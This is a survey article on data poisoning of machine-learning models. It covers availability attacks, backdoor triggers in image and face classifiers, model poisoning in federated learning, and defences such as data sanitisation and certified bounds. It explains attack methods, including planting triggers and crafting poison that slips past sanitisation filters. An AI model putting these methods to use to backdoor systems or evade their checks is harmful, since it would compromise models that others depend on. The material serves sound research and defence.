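# Data poisoning attacks: backdoors, availability attacks and the threat to federated learning

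## Training data, two kinds of attack, and federated learning

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers have studied it since the 2000s, first against spam filters and other security software and later against neural networks for images, speech and text. Most of the work concerns two kinds of attack. A backdoor attack makes a model give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular pattern, phrase or feature (the trigger), while the model behaves normally on everything else. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy across ordinary inputs. Both are a particular worry in federated learning, where many parties, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together and nobody can inspect the data the others hold.

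### How examples become a model

The usual victim in this literature is a classifier, a model that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Inside it is a formula with adjustable numbers, the parameters, of which a neural network can have millions or billions. To train it, a developer collects examples (inputs with their correct labels) and picks a loss function, a measure that is large when the model's answer to an example is bad and close to zero when the answer is good. Training is the search for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

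$$\min_w f(w), \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

Here $w$ is the set of parameters, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of example $i$, $\ell$ is the loss and $n$ is the number of examples. The search usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on them, and makes that change.

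Every example counts for $1/n$ of the total, and the formula has no term for where an example came from. If a model ignores its input and always predicts the same number $w$, the $w$ that minimizes squared error is the mean of the training values. Ninety-nine examples with the value 10 give $w = 10$, and adding one forged example with the value 1,010 raises $w$ to 20. Real classifiers are harder to skew this way, if only because a forged label must come from a fixed list and cannot be a thousand units off. But a large network has enough parameters to fit both the honest examples and a small batch of forged ones, which is what a backdoor requires.

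In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) attribute the risk of poisoning to cost. Gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations take it from outside repositories that an attacker may already have tampered with. Others download a model that somebody else has trained and adjust it, or hand all the training to a contractor, which also gives outsiders a way in.

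Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, though not often. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe three documented cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day of conversations with Twitter users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also uploaded near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which caused that family to be misclassified. All three systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

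Poisoning happens during training, whereas an evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input, for example by putting marks on a stop sign so that a classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The NIST taxonomy also separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. It places evasion at deployment, along with privacy attacks, which try to extract information about the training data or the model. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker plants the backdoor during training and uses it after deployment.

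### What a tester would see

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, none used in training, that the model classifies correctly. A tester who knows the trigger can also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. The figures below are invented and assume a classifier with ten classes.

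| Training (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Must the attacker touch the input at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data only | 92% | 1% | No attacker |
| Backdoor attack | 91% | 97% | Yes, to add the trigger, unless the trigger is a natural feature |
| Availability attack | 61% | 4% | No |

The 1% and the 4% are ordinary mistakes. If a model misclassifies 39% of inputs and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will assign about 4% of inputs to each wrong class, with or without a trigger.

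A tester who measures only clean accuracy would pass the model with the backdoor. A one-point difference in accuracy is well within the variation between two honest training runs, and only somebody who knows what to add to the input would see the 97%. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance measures usually expose an availability attack. That holds for a fall from 92% to 61%, but a tester can recognise a smaller fall only by knowing roughly what the accuracy should have been. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of poisoning in federated learning, considers a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but that an attack holds to between 78% and 82%. The operator has no honest copy to compare it with, and may conclude that 80% is the best the task allows.

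The last column also needs a qualification. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test data. This holds when the trigger is artificial, like a small patch in the corner of an image. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from Google and two dozen other institutions, also describes "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is a property that some inputs already have. Its example is a model that classifies every green car as a bird, so nobody has to tamper with the photograph.

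A third aim, targeted poisoning, is to make the model get a few specific inputs wrong, such as photographs of one person, without using a trigger or reducing its overall accuracy.

"Availability attack" has an older and a newer sense in poisoning research. The word comes from computer security, where a loss of availability means that legitimate users can no longer rely on a service. (NIST also applies it to attacks that slow a finished model down by sending it inputs that take a lot of computation.) In the older sense, the attacker adds a limited number of harmful examples to an otherwise honest data set. There is no limit on how far the attacker may change these examples, so they tend to stand out. In the newer sense, the attacker alters every example slightly and leaves all the labels correct. A typical limit is 8/255, which means that no colour value in an image, on the usual scale from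 0 to 255, changes by more than 8. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes both kinds of attack.

The newer kind can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs almost to the level of random guessing, which would be about 10% for ten classes, according to *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023). It also tends to have a different purpose. For example, the "attacker" may be the owner of the data, who alters all the photographs they publish so that a model trained on them without permission is useless.

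Papers use the names of these attacks differently. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) uses "availability attack" for altering a whole data set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses the term only in that sense and calls the addition of harmful examples "indiscriminate data poisoning". Cinà and colleagues use "indiscriminate" for any attack that manipulates a fraction of the data to raise the error on all inputs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists other names for the newer kind of attack, which alters the whole data set, including "delusive attacks" and "generalization attacks". "Unlearnable examples" is the least ambiguous name for this kind.

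### One round of federated learning

In everything so far, one developer holds all the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a paper from Google, proposed a different arrangement under the name federated learning. Their motive was privacy. What people type on a phone is good training material for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, and there are good reasons not to collect it in a data centre. So the data stays where it is and the model travels. The parties that hold data are the clients, and the party that coordinates them is the server. Training runs in rounds, and a typical round goes like this:

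1. The server picks a set of clients from those available. Phones may be eligible only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends the picked clients the current shared model, together with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which moves the parameters a little. The difference between the parameters after training and those it received is the client's update.
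4. The clients send their updates back, and the server combines them according to some formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from the result.

The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging, is a weighted average in which a client with more data counts for more:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

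Here $u_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the clients' complete models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. This rule is still the default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities, and all of them support it.

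If a model has a single parameter, currently 2.00, and three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, the clients' weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If local training gives them the updates +1.0, −0.5 and +0.2, the weighted sum is 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.07, so the new parameter is 2.07. Averaging the three local models, 3.0, 1.5 and 2.2, with the same weights gives the same result. In a larger model, the server repeats the calculation for every parameter.

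The three updates disagree, and one even points the other way, although all three clients are honest. This is normal in federated learning, because each phone holds its owner's vocabulary and photographs, and some people use their phones far more than others. Researchers call such uneven data "non-IID" or "heterogeneous". This unevenness makes a dishonest update harder to spot by how much it differs from the rest.

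### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In federated learning, each client keeps its training data and sends the server only a model update. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can still reveal private information: for a simple text model with one parameter per word, the non-zero entries can show exactly which words the user typed. But the server never receives the training examples, so it cannot check them for forged labels or odd images.

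A dishonest client can therefore interfere at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples on the client, and the client's unmodified training program then computes an update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker ignores the examples and sends any update it chooses. Suppose the first client in the three-client example is dishonest. It has only a tenth of the weight, but if it sends +20 instead of +1.0, it contributes +2.0 and the new parameter becomes 3.97. To get the same result by data poisoning, the attacker would have to find examples on which the honest program moves the parameter by 20, and there may be none. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of $\max(x, y)$, which changes at a rate of either 0 or 1 when $x$ changes, whatever the inputs. No choice of data can make the training program compute a rate of 50, but a model poisoner can send 50 directly.

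Model poisoning also gives the attacker better information, because the attacker receives the current shared model whenever the server picks one of its clients and can tailor the next update to it. Avent and colleagues therefore treat full knowledge of the parameters as the usual assumption in federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree about data poisoning. The copy of the model that a phone uses for its predictions is not the copy in training, so an attacker who can only feed the phone bad data learns nothing about the model under attack.

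Data poisoning is easier to carry out than model poisoning. Typing nonsense into a keyboard app, or having many people do so, needs no special skill, whereas replacing the update requires breaking the device's security and tampering with the training code. An attacker could therefore plausibly control more clients for data poisoning, though how many in either case is disputed.

Data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, because corrupt data produces a corrupt update. A defence that withstood arbitrary updates would therefore withstand corrupt data as well. In 2019, Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but they knew of no formal statement to that effect.

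The NIST taxonomy uses these terms in nearly the same way, but its "model poisoning" is broader. Federated learning is the most common setting, but the term also covers a supplier tampering with a finished model or its training code. Names for the attacker's aims vary more. Avent and colleagues call backdoor attacks "targeted" and availability attacks "untargeted", although "targeted" is also used for poisoning aimed at single inputs. Chen and colleagues call the untargeted kind a "Byzantine attack", after an older distributed computing term for a component that may send arbitrary messages.

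### Federations of devices and of institutions

How much one dishonest client matters depends on the type of federation. A "cross-device" federation trains a model across phones or similar devices. Google has used this type for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Avent and colleagues describe a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Five per cent or more of the chosen devices may drop out before a round ends, and the server generally has no lasting identifier for recognising a device that returns.

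In cross-silo federated learning, a few organisations that cannot share their records, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. Huang, Huang and Liu's *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) puts the usual number of members at no more than a hundred, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a range from two to hundreds. The members know one another, are nearly always online, and normally take part in every round.

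Suppose a server trains a model across ten million phones, choosing 1,000 at random in each of 2,000 rounds. Any given phone has about an 18% chance of ever taking part, and one that does will probably take part only once, as one of a thousand contributors. If five hospitals with equal amounts of data train a model together, each has a fifth of the weight in every round and can adjust its behaviour as training goes on. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single client may have an insignificant effect among devices and an enormous one among institutions.

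Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in federated learning among institutions, because the members are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. Contracts discourage a bank from cheating its partners, but they do less to stop an intruder in the bank's network.

### What secure aggregation hides

Because updates can leak private information, some systems add secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server learn the sum of the updates in a round but no individual update. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the three-client example, the weighted contributions are +0.10, −0.15 and +0.12. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share the mask 5, clients 1 and 3 share 3, and clients 2 and 3 share 7, and the lower-numbered client in each pair adds.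 The server then receives 8.10, 1.85 and −9.88. The masks hide each client's contribution but cancel in the sum, which is still 0.07. Working protocols draw the masks from a range that makes each message look completely random, and they can recover the sum when some clients drop out during the round.

Avent and colleagues list several limits to this protection. The server still sees the total for each round, which may itself leak information. The protocols they survey also depend on the server behaving honestly while the clients exchange keys. Most important for poisoning, the protocols cannot check that a client's input is well formed. If client 1 submits its false +20, the masks hide that update just as they hide the honest ones, so the server gets a sum of 1.97 and cannot tell which of the three clients is responsible, or whether any of them is.

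It is hard to say how many running systems are in this position. Chen and colleagues note that more than half of the industrial platforms they compare (five of nine, by their listing) do not use secure aggregation. Without it, the server would be free to examine updates one by one. But two of the five are simulators, with no real clients whose privacy needs protecting, and the other three offer different cryptographic tools that can also keep individual updates from the server.

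## Attacks on overall accuracy, from 2004

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail that strangers write. Many filters of the early 2000s counted words, so a word common in spam and rare in legitimate mail became evidence of spam. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a filter of this kind. In the first he padded a short spam message with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second he also hid an image in each message to see which ones arrived, and he trained a second filter on the padding words in those. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that would get spam past that user's filter. The second attack worked but was impractical, and a mail program that does not load remote images stops it.

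Both attacks search for a message that the filter will let through, which makes them closer to evasion than to poisoning. In the same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University attacked the filter itself by adding common English words to the spam in its training and test mail. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2005, however, Lowd and Meek reported that retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training mail contained poisoned messages.

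### Flooding a filter with ordinary words

Lowd and Meek's attacks tried to get spam delivered. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried to make a filter discard so much legitimate mail that its user would switch it off. Their target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It gives each word $w$ a score between 0 and 1:

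$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. SpamBayes shifts the scores of rarely seen words towards a default, then combines the most informative scores in a message into one number. It classifies the message as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

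The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns from them. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "orthodontist" occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam. Its spam score is 0. After 101 dictionary emails, 101 of 5,101 spam messages contain it, or 2.0%, against 0.1% of the legitimate ones, and the score rises to 0.95. The score of a common word rises less. If "meeting" occurs in 200 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, its score goes from 0.05 to 0.35.

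Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than a 98,568-word dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the honest mail combined. Their main defence measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and excludes from training any that does serious harm. It greatly reduced the damage, probably because a message containing a whole dictionary does noticeable harm by itself.

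Attackers who target Gmail's filter have the opposite aim. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" in the hope that the filter would let more spam through. Bursztein does not say how much the filter changed. He recommends limiting how much of the training data any one user or internet address can supply, comparing each new model with its predecessor on the same traffic, and holding back any model that fails on a fixed set of curated examples.

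### Choosing the point that does most damage

The dictionary attack needs no calculation, because adding a word to an attack email can only raise the scores of later messages. Most classifiers offer no such shortcut, and the attacker has to work out where a forged example would hurt most. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to do this for one widely used kind of classifier. Their problem has two levels:

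$$\max_{x_c}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(x_c)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(x_c) = \arg\min_{w}\; L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\};\, w\big)$$

The inner level, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $w^*$ with the lowest loss on the training set $D_{\text{tr}}$ plus one forged example with input $x_c$ and label $y_c$. At the outer level, the attacker picks $x_c$ to maximize the trained model's loss on fresh examples, $L_{\text{val}}$. This is hard because every candidate $x_c$ leads to a different trained model.

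Both levels are easy to compute for a toy classifier. Each input is a single number, and there are 100 training points in each of two classes. Class A has a mean of 0 and class B a mean of 10, and the victim puts the cutoff midway between the means, at 5. The attacker may add ten points labelled A. If all ten lie at 100, the mean of A becomes 1,000/110 = 9.09 and the cutoff moves to 9.55. If the points in class B scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the share of class B on the wrong side of the cutoff rises from 0.6% to 41%.

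The attacker can find this direction by calculating how a small move changes the cutoff. If all ten points move one unit to the right, the mean of A rises by 10/110 and the cutoff by half of that, about 0.045. This rate of change, the gradient, is the same everywhere, so moving the points further right always helps the attacker.

A support vector machine (SVM) takes more work. It separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side, and it allows some examples to violate the margin for a penalty. After training, each example has a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and a maximum $C$. Examples well clear of the margin have weight 0 and don't affect the boundary. Those exactly on the margin have weights in between, and those inside it or on the wrong side have weight $C$.

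Biggio and colleagues used the fact that these conditions must still hold after the victim retrains. If the attacker moves the forged example slightly in a direction $u$, every example on the margin has to stay on it. For each such example $i$ this gives

$$\sum_{j} Q_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial Q_{ic}}{\partial u}\,\alpha_c + y_i\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad \sum_j y_j\,\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} = 0$$

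where $j$ runs over the examples on the margin, $Q_{ij}$ measures how similar examples $i$ and $j$ are (with a minus sign if their labels differ), $y_i$ is a label of +1 or −1, $\alpha_c$ is the weight of the forged example and $b$ is the boundary's offset. These are linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. Their solution predicts how the retrained boundary will shift, and from that the attacker gets the gradient of the loss on fresh examples. The attack then runs as follows:

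1. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Solve the equations to find the direction in which the loss on fresh examples rises fastest.
4. Move the example a small step that way, update the SVM, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every example stays in its group. If the forged example moves past the margin on its own side, $\alpha_c$ becomes 0, the gradient vanishes and the attack stops making progress. With a linear SVM, as with the toy classifier, the loss can rise without limit as the forged example moves away, so Biggio and colleagues confined the example to a fixed range.

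They tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, one forged image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image did much less. The forged images came to look like the class whose label they carried. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened at the bottom until it resembled a 1.

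Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the victim's training data. They concede this is usually unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead. Their training sets had only a hundred images, and results varied a lot from one random set to another. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reran the attack with the poisoned share fixed at 3% and found that it weakened as the training set grew.

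### Filters and what they guarantee

The ten points at 100 in the toy example are easy to spot. Discarding suspicious training examples before training is called data sanitisation. If the defender discards everything beyond 15, the attacker can do no better than place all ten points at 15. The mean of A is then 150/110 = 1.36, the cutoff is about 5.7, and only 1.5% of class B is misclassified.

The toy example also yields a guarantee. No attacker with ten points can push the cutoff past 5.7 while this filter is in place, however clever the attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived approximate guarantees of this kind for real classifiers. Suppose there are $n$ clean examples $D_c$, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ more, and the filter accepts only examples in a set $F$. For any choice of parameters $\theta$, define

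$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

With enough data, the victim's loss on fresh inputs is close to its loss on the clean training examples. Losses are never negative, so the loss on clean examples is at most the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples. Training minimizes this combined loss, so it is no higher than it would be with any other parameters $\theta$. For a fixed $\theta$, the attacker maximizes the combined loss by putting every poisoned example at the permitted point where $\theta$ has the highest loss, which gives $U(\theta)$.

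Every $\theta$ therefore gives an upper limit on the damage, and the algorithm searches for the lowest such limit. It alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current $\theta$ and adjusting $\theta$ to account for it. The points it collects form an actual attack, and if that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, no other attack can do much more. The argument assumes that the filter does not discard important clean data and that the loss is convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck at a bad solution. The loss is convex for SVMs but not for neural networks.

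Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class, either in any direction or along the line between the two centres. They first gave the filter the true centres, which no real defender has. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of their attacks pushed an SVM's error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. But when a classifier had to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB, 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to make harmful examples that lie no further from the centre than clean ones.

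A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that already contains the poison. In the toy example, suppose the filter keeps points within 15 of their class mean and the attacker has 30 points. If the filter uses the true mean of 0, the attacker does best by placing the points at 15, which moves the cutoff to 6.7. If it uses the measured mean, the poisoned points shift that mean towards themselves, so they can sit at 19.5 and move the cutoff to 7.25. The effect was much larger in the experiments, where 30% poison with estimated centres raised the error in telling 1s from 7s from 1% to 40%. At 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the image tasks were safe.

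Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to pass five filters. Besides the two distance rules, they covered filters that remove examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a first model fits badly, and examples that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Two ideas did most of the work:

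- **Clustering.** The neighbour filter measures the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour. Six identical forged examples are at distance zero from one another, so they pass even if they are far from everything else.
- **Decoy parameters.** The attacker first looks for a model that does badly on fresh inputs but fits the training data fairly well, then computes forged examples that make training arrive at that model. Since the resulting model fits the forged examples, a filter that looks for badly fitting ones finds little wrong with them.

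With 3% poison, error rose from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews and from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier on a set of Enron emails. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. Their attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the defender's procedure. The filters are also automatic, and a person reading the forged reviews might well notice something odd. Still, a filter that stops older attacks may offer little protection against an attacker who has studied it.

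### Why neural networks were harder to damage

All of these victims are linear classifiers, which weigh the input's features and draw a single flat boundary. The attacks were difficult to extend to neural networks because of the inner level. To follow the gradient, the attacker must know how a change in one forged example affects millions of trained parameters, and the simple equations of the SVM no longer apply. Older methods also built their forged examples one at a time. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that one such method took 2,153 hours to lower the accuracy of a small MNIST network by 0.09 points.

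One attack trains a second network to produce the poison by altering training images while keeping their labels. Each update to this network includes an estimate of how the victim model's parameters would shift in response, and the victim takes 20 training steps for each of the attacker's. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean data plus 3% poison. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A small network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.13% to 98.02%. Flipping labels on the same number of images lowered either network's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

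Such results leave open whether the attacks were weak or whether some limit protects the networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) looked for such a limit in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They choose a bad model in advance and ask how much poisoned data it takes for training to end there. Training can settle only where the gradients from all the examples cancel out, so the gradients from the poisoned examples must exactly cancel those from the clean ones.

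For a two-class linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, one example's pull along the target parameters $w$ is $-t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is the score $w$ gives to the example's label (positive if the model gets it right). Clean examples that the bad model gets wrong have negative $t$ and so a positive pull. The poison has to supply negative pull, and this expression never goes below about −0.28. Poisoned examples that the bad model gets wrong pull the wrong way, and those it gets right with great confidence hardly pull at all. The number of poisoned examples per clean example, $\varepsilon_d$, must therefore satisfy

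$$\varepsilon_d \ge \tau = \frac{\text{average pull of the clean examples}}{0.28}$$

If the bad model scores every clean example at −1, the average clean pull is 0.73 and the attacker needs about 2.6 poisoned examples for each clean one. Least-squares regression models have no such minimum, so one sufficiently extreme example can shift the model's fit anywhere.

The threshold applies to one chosen bad model. Another model that is nearly as bad may need much less poison. At a score of −0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.19. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. With ten classes, the provable threshold is about a quarter of the one Lu and colleagues use in their experiments, which is 1.29 for their ResNet-18 target and implies more poison than clean data.

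However, an attack can do harm without reaching its target. Gradient Canceling adjusts the forged images until their combined gradient comes as close as possible to cancelling that of the clean data. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | Gradient Canceling (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
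| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 | about 23 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | under 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | under 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 |

The forged images behind the last column may contain pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss for the small convolutional network shrank from 9.6 to 5.9 points, and a filter that removes examples with unusual gradients cut it further, to 4.4.

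The catch was worse on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tested Gradient Canceling there, requiring it to produce valid images and letting it change 2.5% of the training set, and the victim's accuracy fell by less than one point. The same paper introduced a much stronger attack, which tackles the two-level problem directly by computing the gradient of the final loss backwards through every step of the victim's training. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images, this attack cut accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data.

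To make this calculation stable, the researchers had to change the victim's training setup, for instance by averaging neighbouring values where the standard network takes the largest. A real attacker could not make such changes, but the same poisoned images still reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard setup. The attack also changes labels and may split one image's label across several classes, which a victim who requires a single label per image would reject. Even so, it suggests that neural networks had seemed robust in good part because earlier attacks were weak.

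*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from still less poison. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit stuck at zero stops learning, because small changes to its parameters no longer affect the loss. Li and colleagues push a private copy of the network into a state where many units are likely to be stuck, then generate images whose effect on the parameters matches that of training examples in that state. They add 200 of these images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 in MNIST. The victim shuffles the combined set and starts training from its own random parameters.

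After five passes through the data, most of the victim models reached 86% to 88% accuracy, against about 96% without poison. Accuracy recovered in some conditions, including both in which the attackers added 2,000 images spread over all ten digits, so ten times the poison did less lasting harm. Each figure comes from a single run of one small network, and Li and colleagues note that longer training might restore accuracy in the other conditions. A loss of nine or ten points is roughly what would result if a network stopped recognising one of the ten digits, which would be narrower damage than a general failure to learn.

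## Hidden triggers in training data, from 2017

An attack on overall accuracy has to outweigh the honest examples, which is hard to do against a neural network. A backdoor attack avoids this difficulty because it aims to change the answer only on inputs that honest data do not contain. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that neural networks readily learn such exceptions. They considered a customer who pays a malicious contractor to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it scores well on examples the contractor has never seen.

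### How a network learns a trigger

For a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack goes like this:

1. Copy some of the training images, for instance of the digit 7.
2. Add the trigger to each copy. One of the triggers Gu and colleagues used was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner.
3. Label each copy with the digit the attacker wants, say 3.
4. Add the copies to the honest images and train as usual.

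The training set now contains pairs of images that differ in one corner pixel and have different labels. The network can match both labels only if its output depends on that pixel. Learning this doesn't cause errors on the clean images, because the pixel is dark in all of them.

A classifier with two classes, "target" and "other", shows what happens to the parameters. Let $z$ be the evidence from the digit's shape, and let $p$ be 1 if the corner pixel is bright and 0 if it is dark. The classifier answers "target" when

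$$z + b\,p > 0$$

and training adjusts $b$. Suppose a typical digit from the other class has $z = -3$. Its copy with the bright pixel has the same $z$ but the label "target", so at $b = 0$ the classifier gets it badly wrong, and its logistic loss is about 3.05. If training raises $b$ to 6, the score becomes +3 and the loss falls to 0.05. For honest images $p$ is 0, so $b$ plays no part in their scores and nothing pushes it back down. The pixel has become a sufficient cue: it produces the answer "target" for any digit whose $z$ is above −6.

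Gu and colleagues tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of digits. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network classified at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger as the digit the attacker chose. In a harder version, the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up. They then moved to photographs of US traffic signs, where a sticker the size of a Post-it note was meant to get a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign.

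| Attack | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit read as the next | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Stop sign, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop sign, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop sign, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages hide this drop, but a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed it. The attack also worked outside the data set. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

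The backdoored traffic-sign networks contained groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present. These units still responded to the sticker after a simulated customer retrained the last layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker appeared.

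Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker. The contractor could change the training settings, and sometimes had to do so to make the network fit the poisoned images. In the digit experiments, the smallest share of poisoned images for which they report a successful attack was 10%.

### Five photographs among 600,000

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few images to that data. An insider on the team that collects the photographs could do this. They attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, aiming to make it mistake somebody for a chosen person, such as an employee with access to a building.

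In the version that needs the fewest poisoned images, the attacker takes one photograph, makes five copies with slight random noise and labels them with the chosen person's name. This was enough for the network to identify other noisy versions of that photograph as the chosen person. A trigger that works on any face needed more images. After training on 57 poisoned images of people wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses, the network identified over 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the chosen person.

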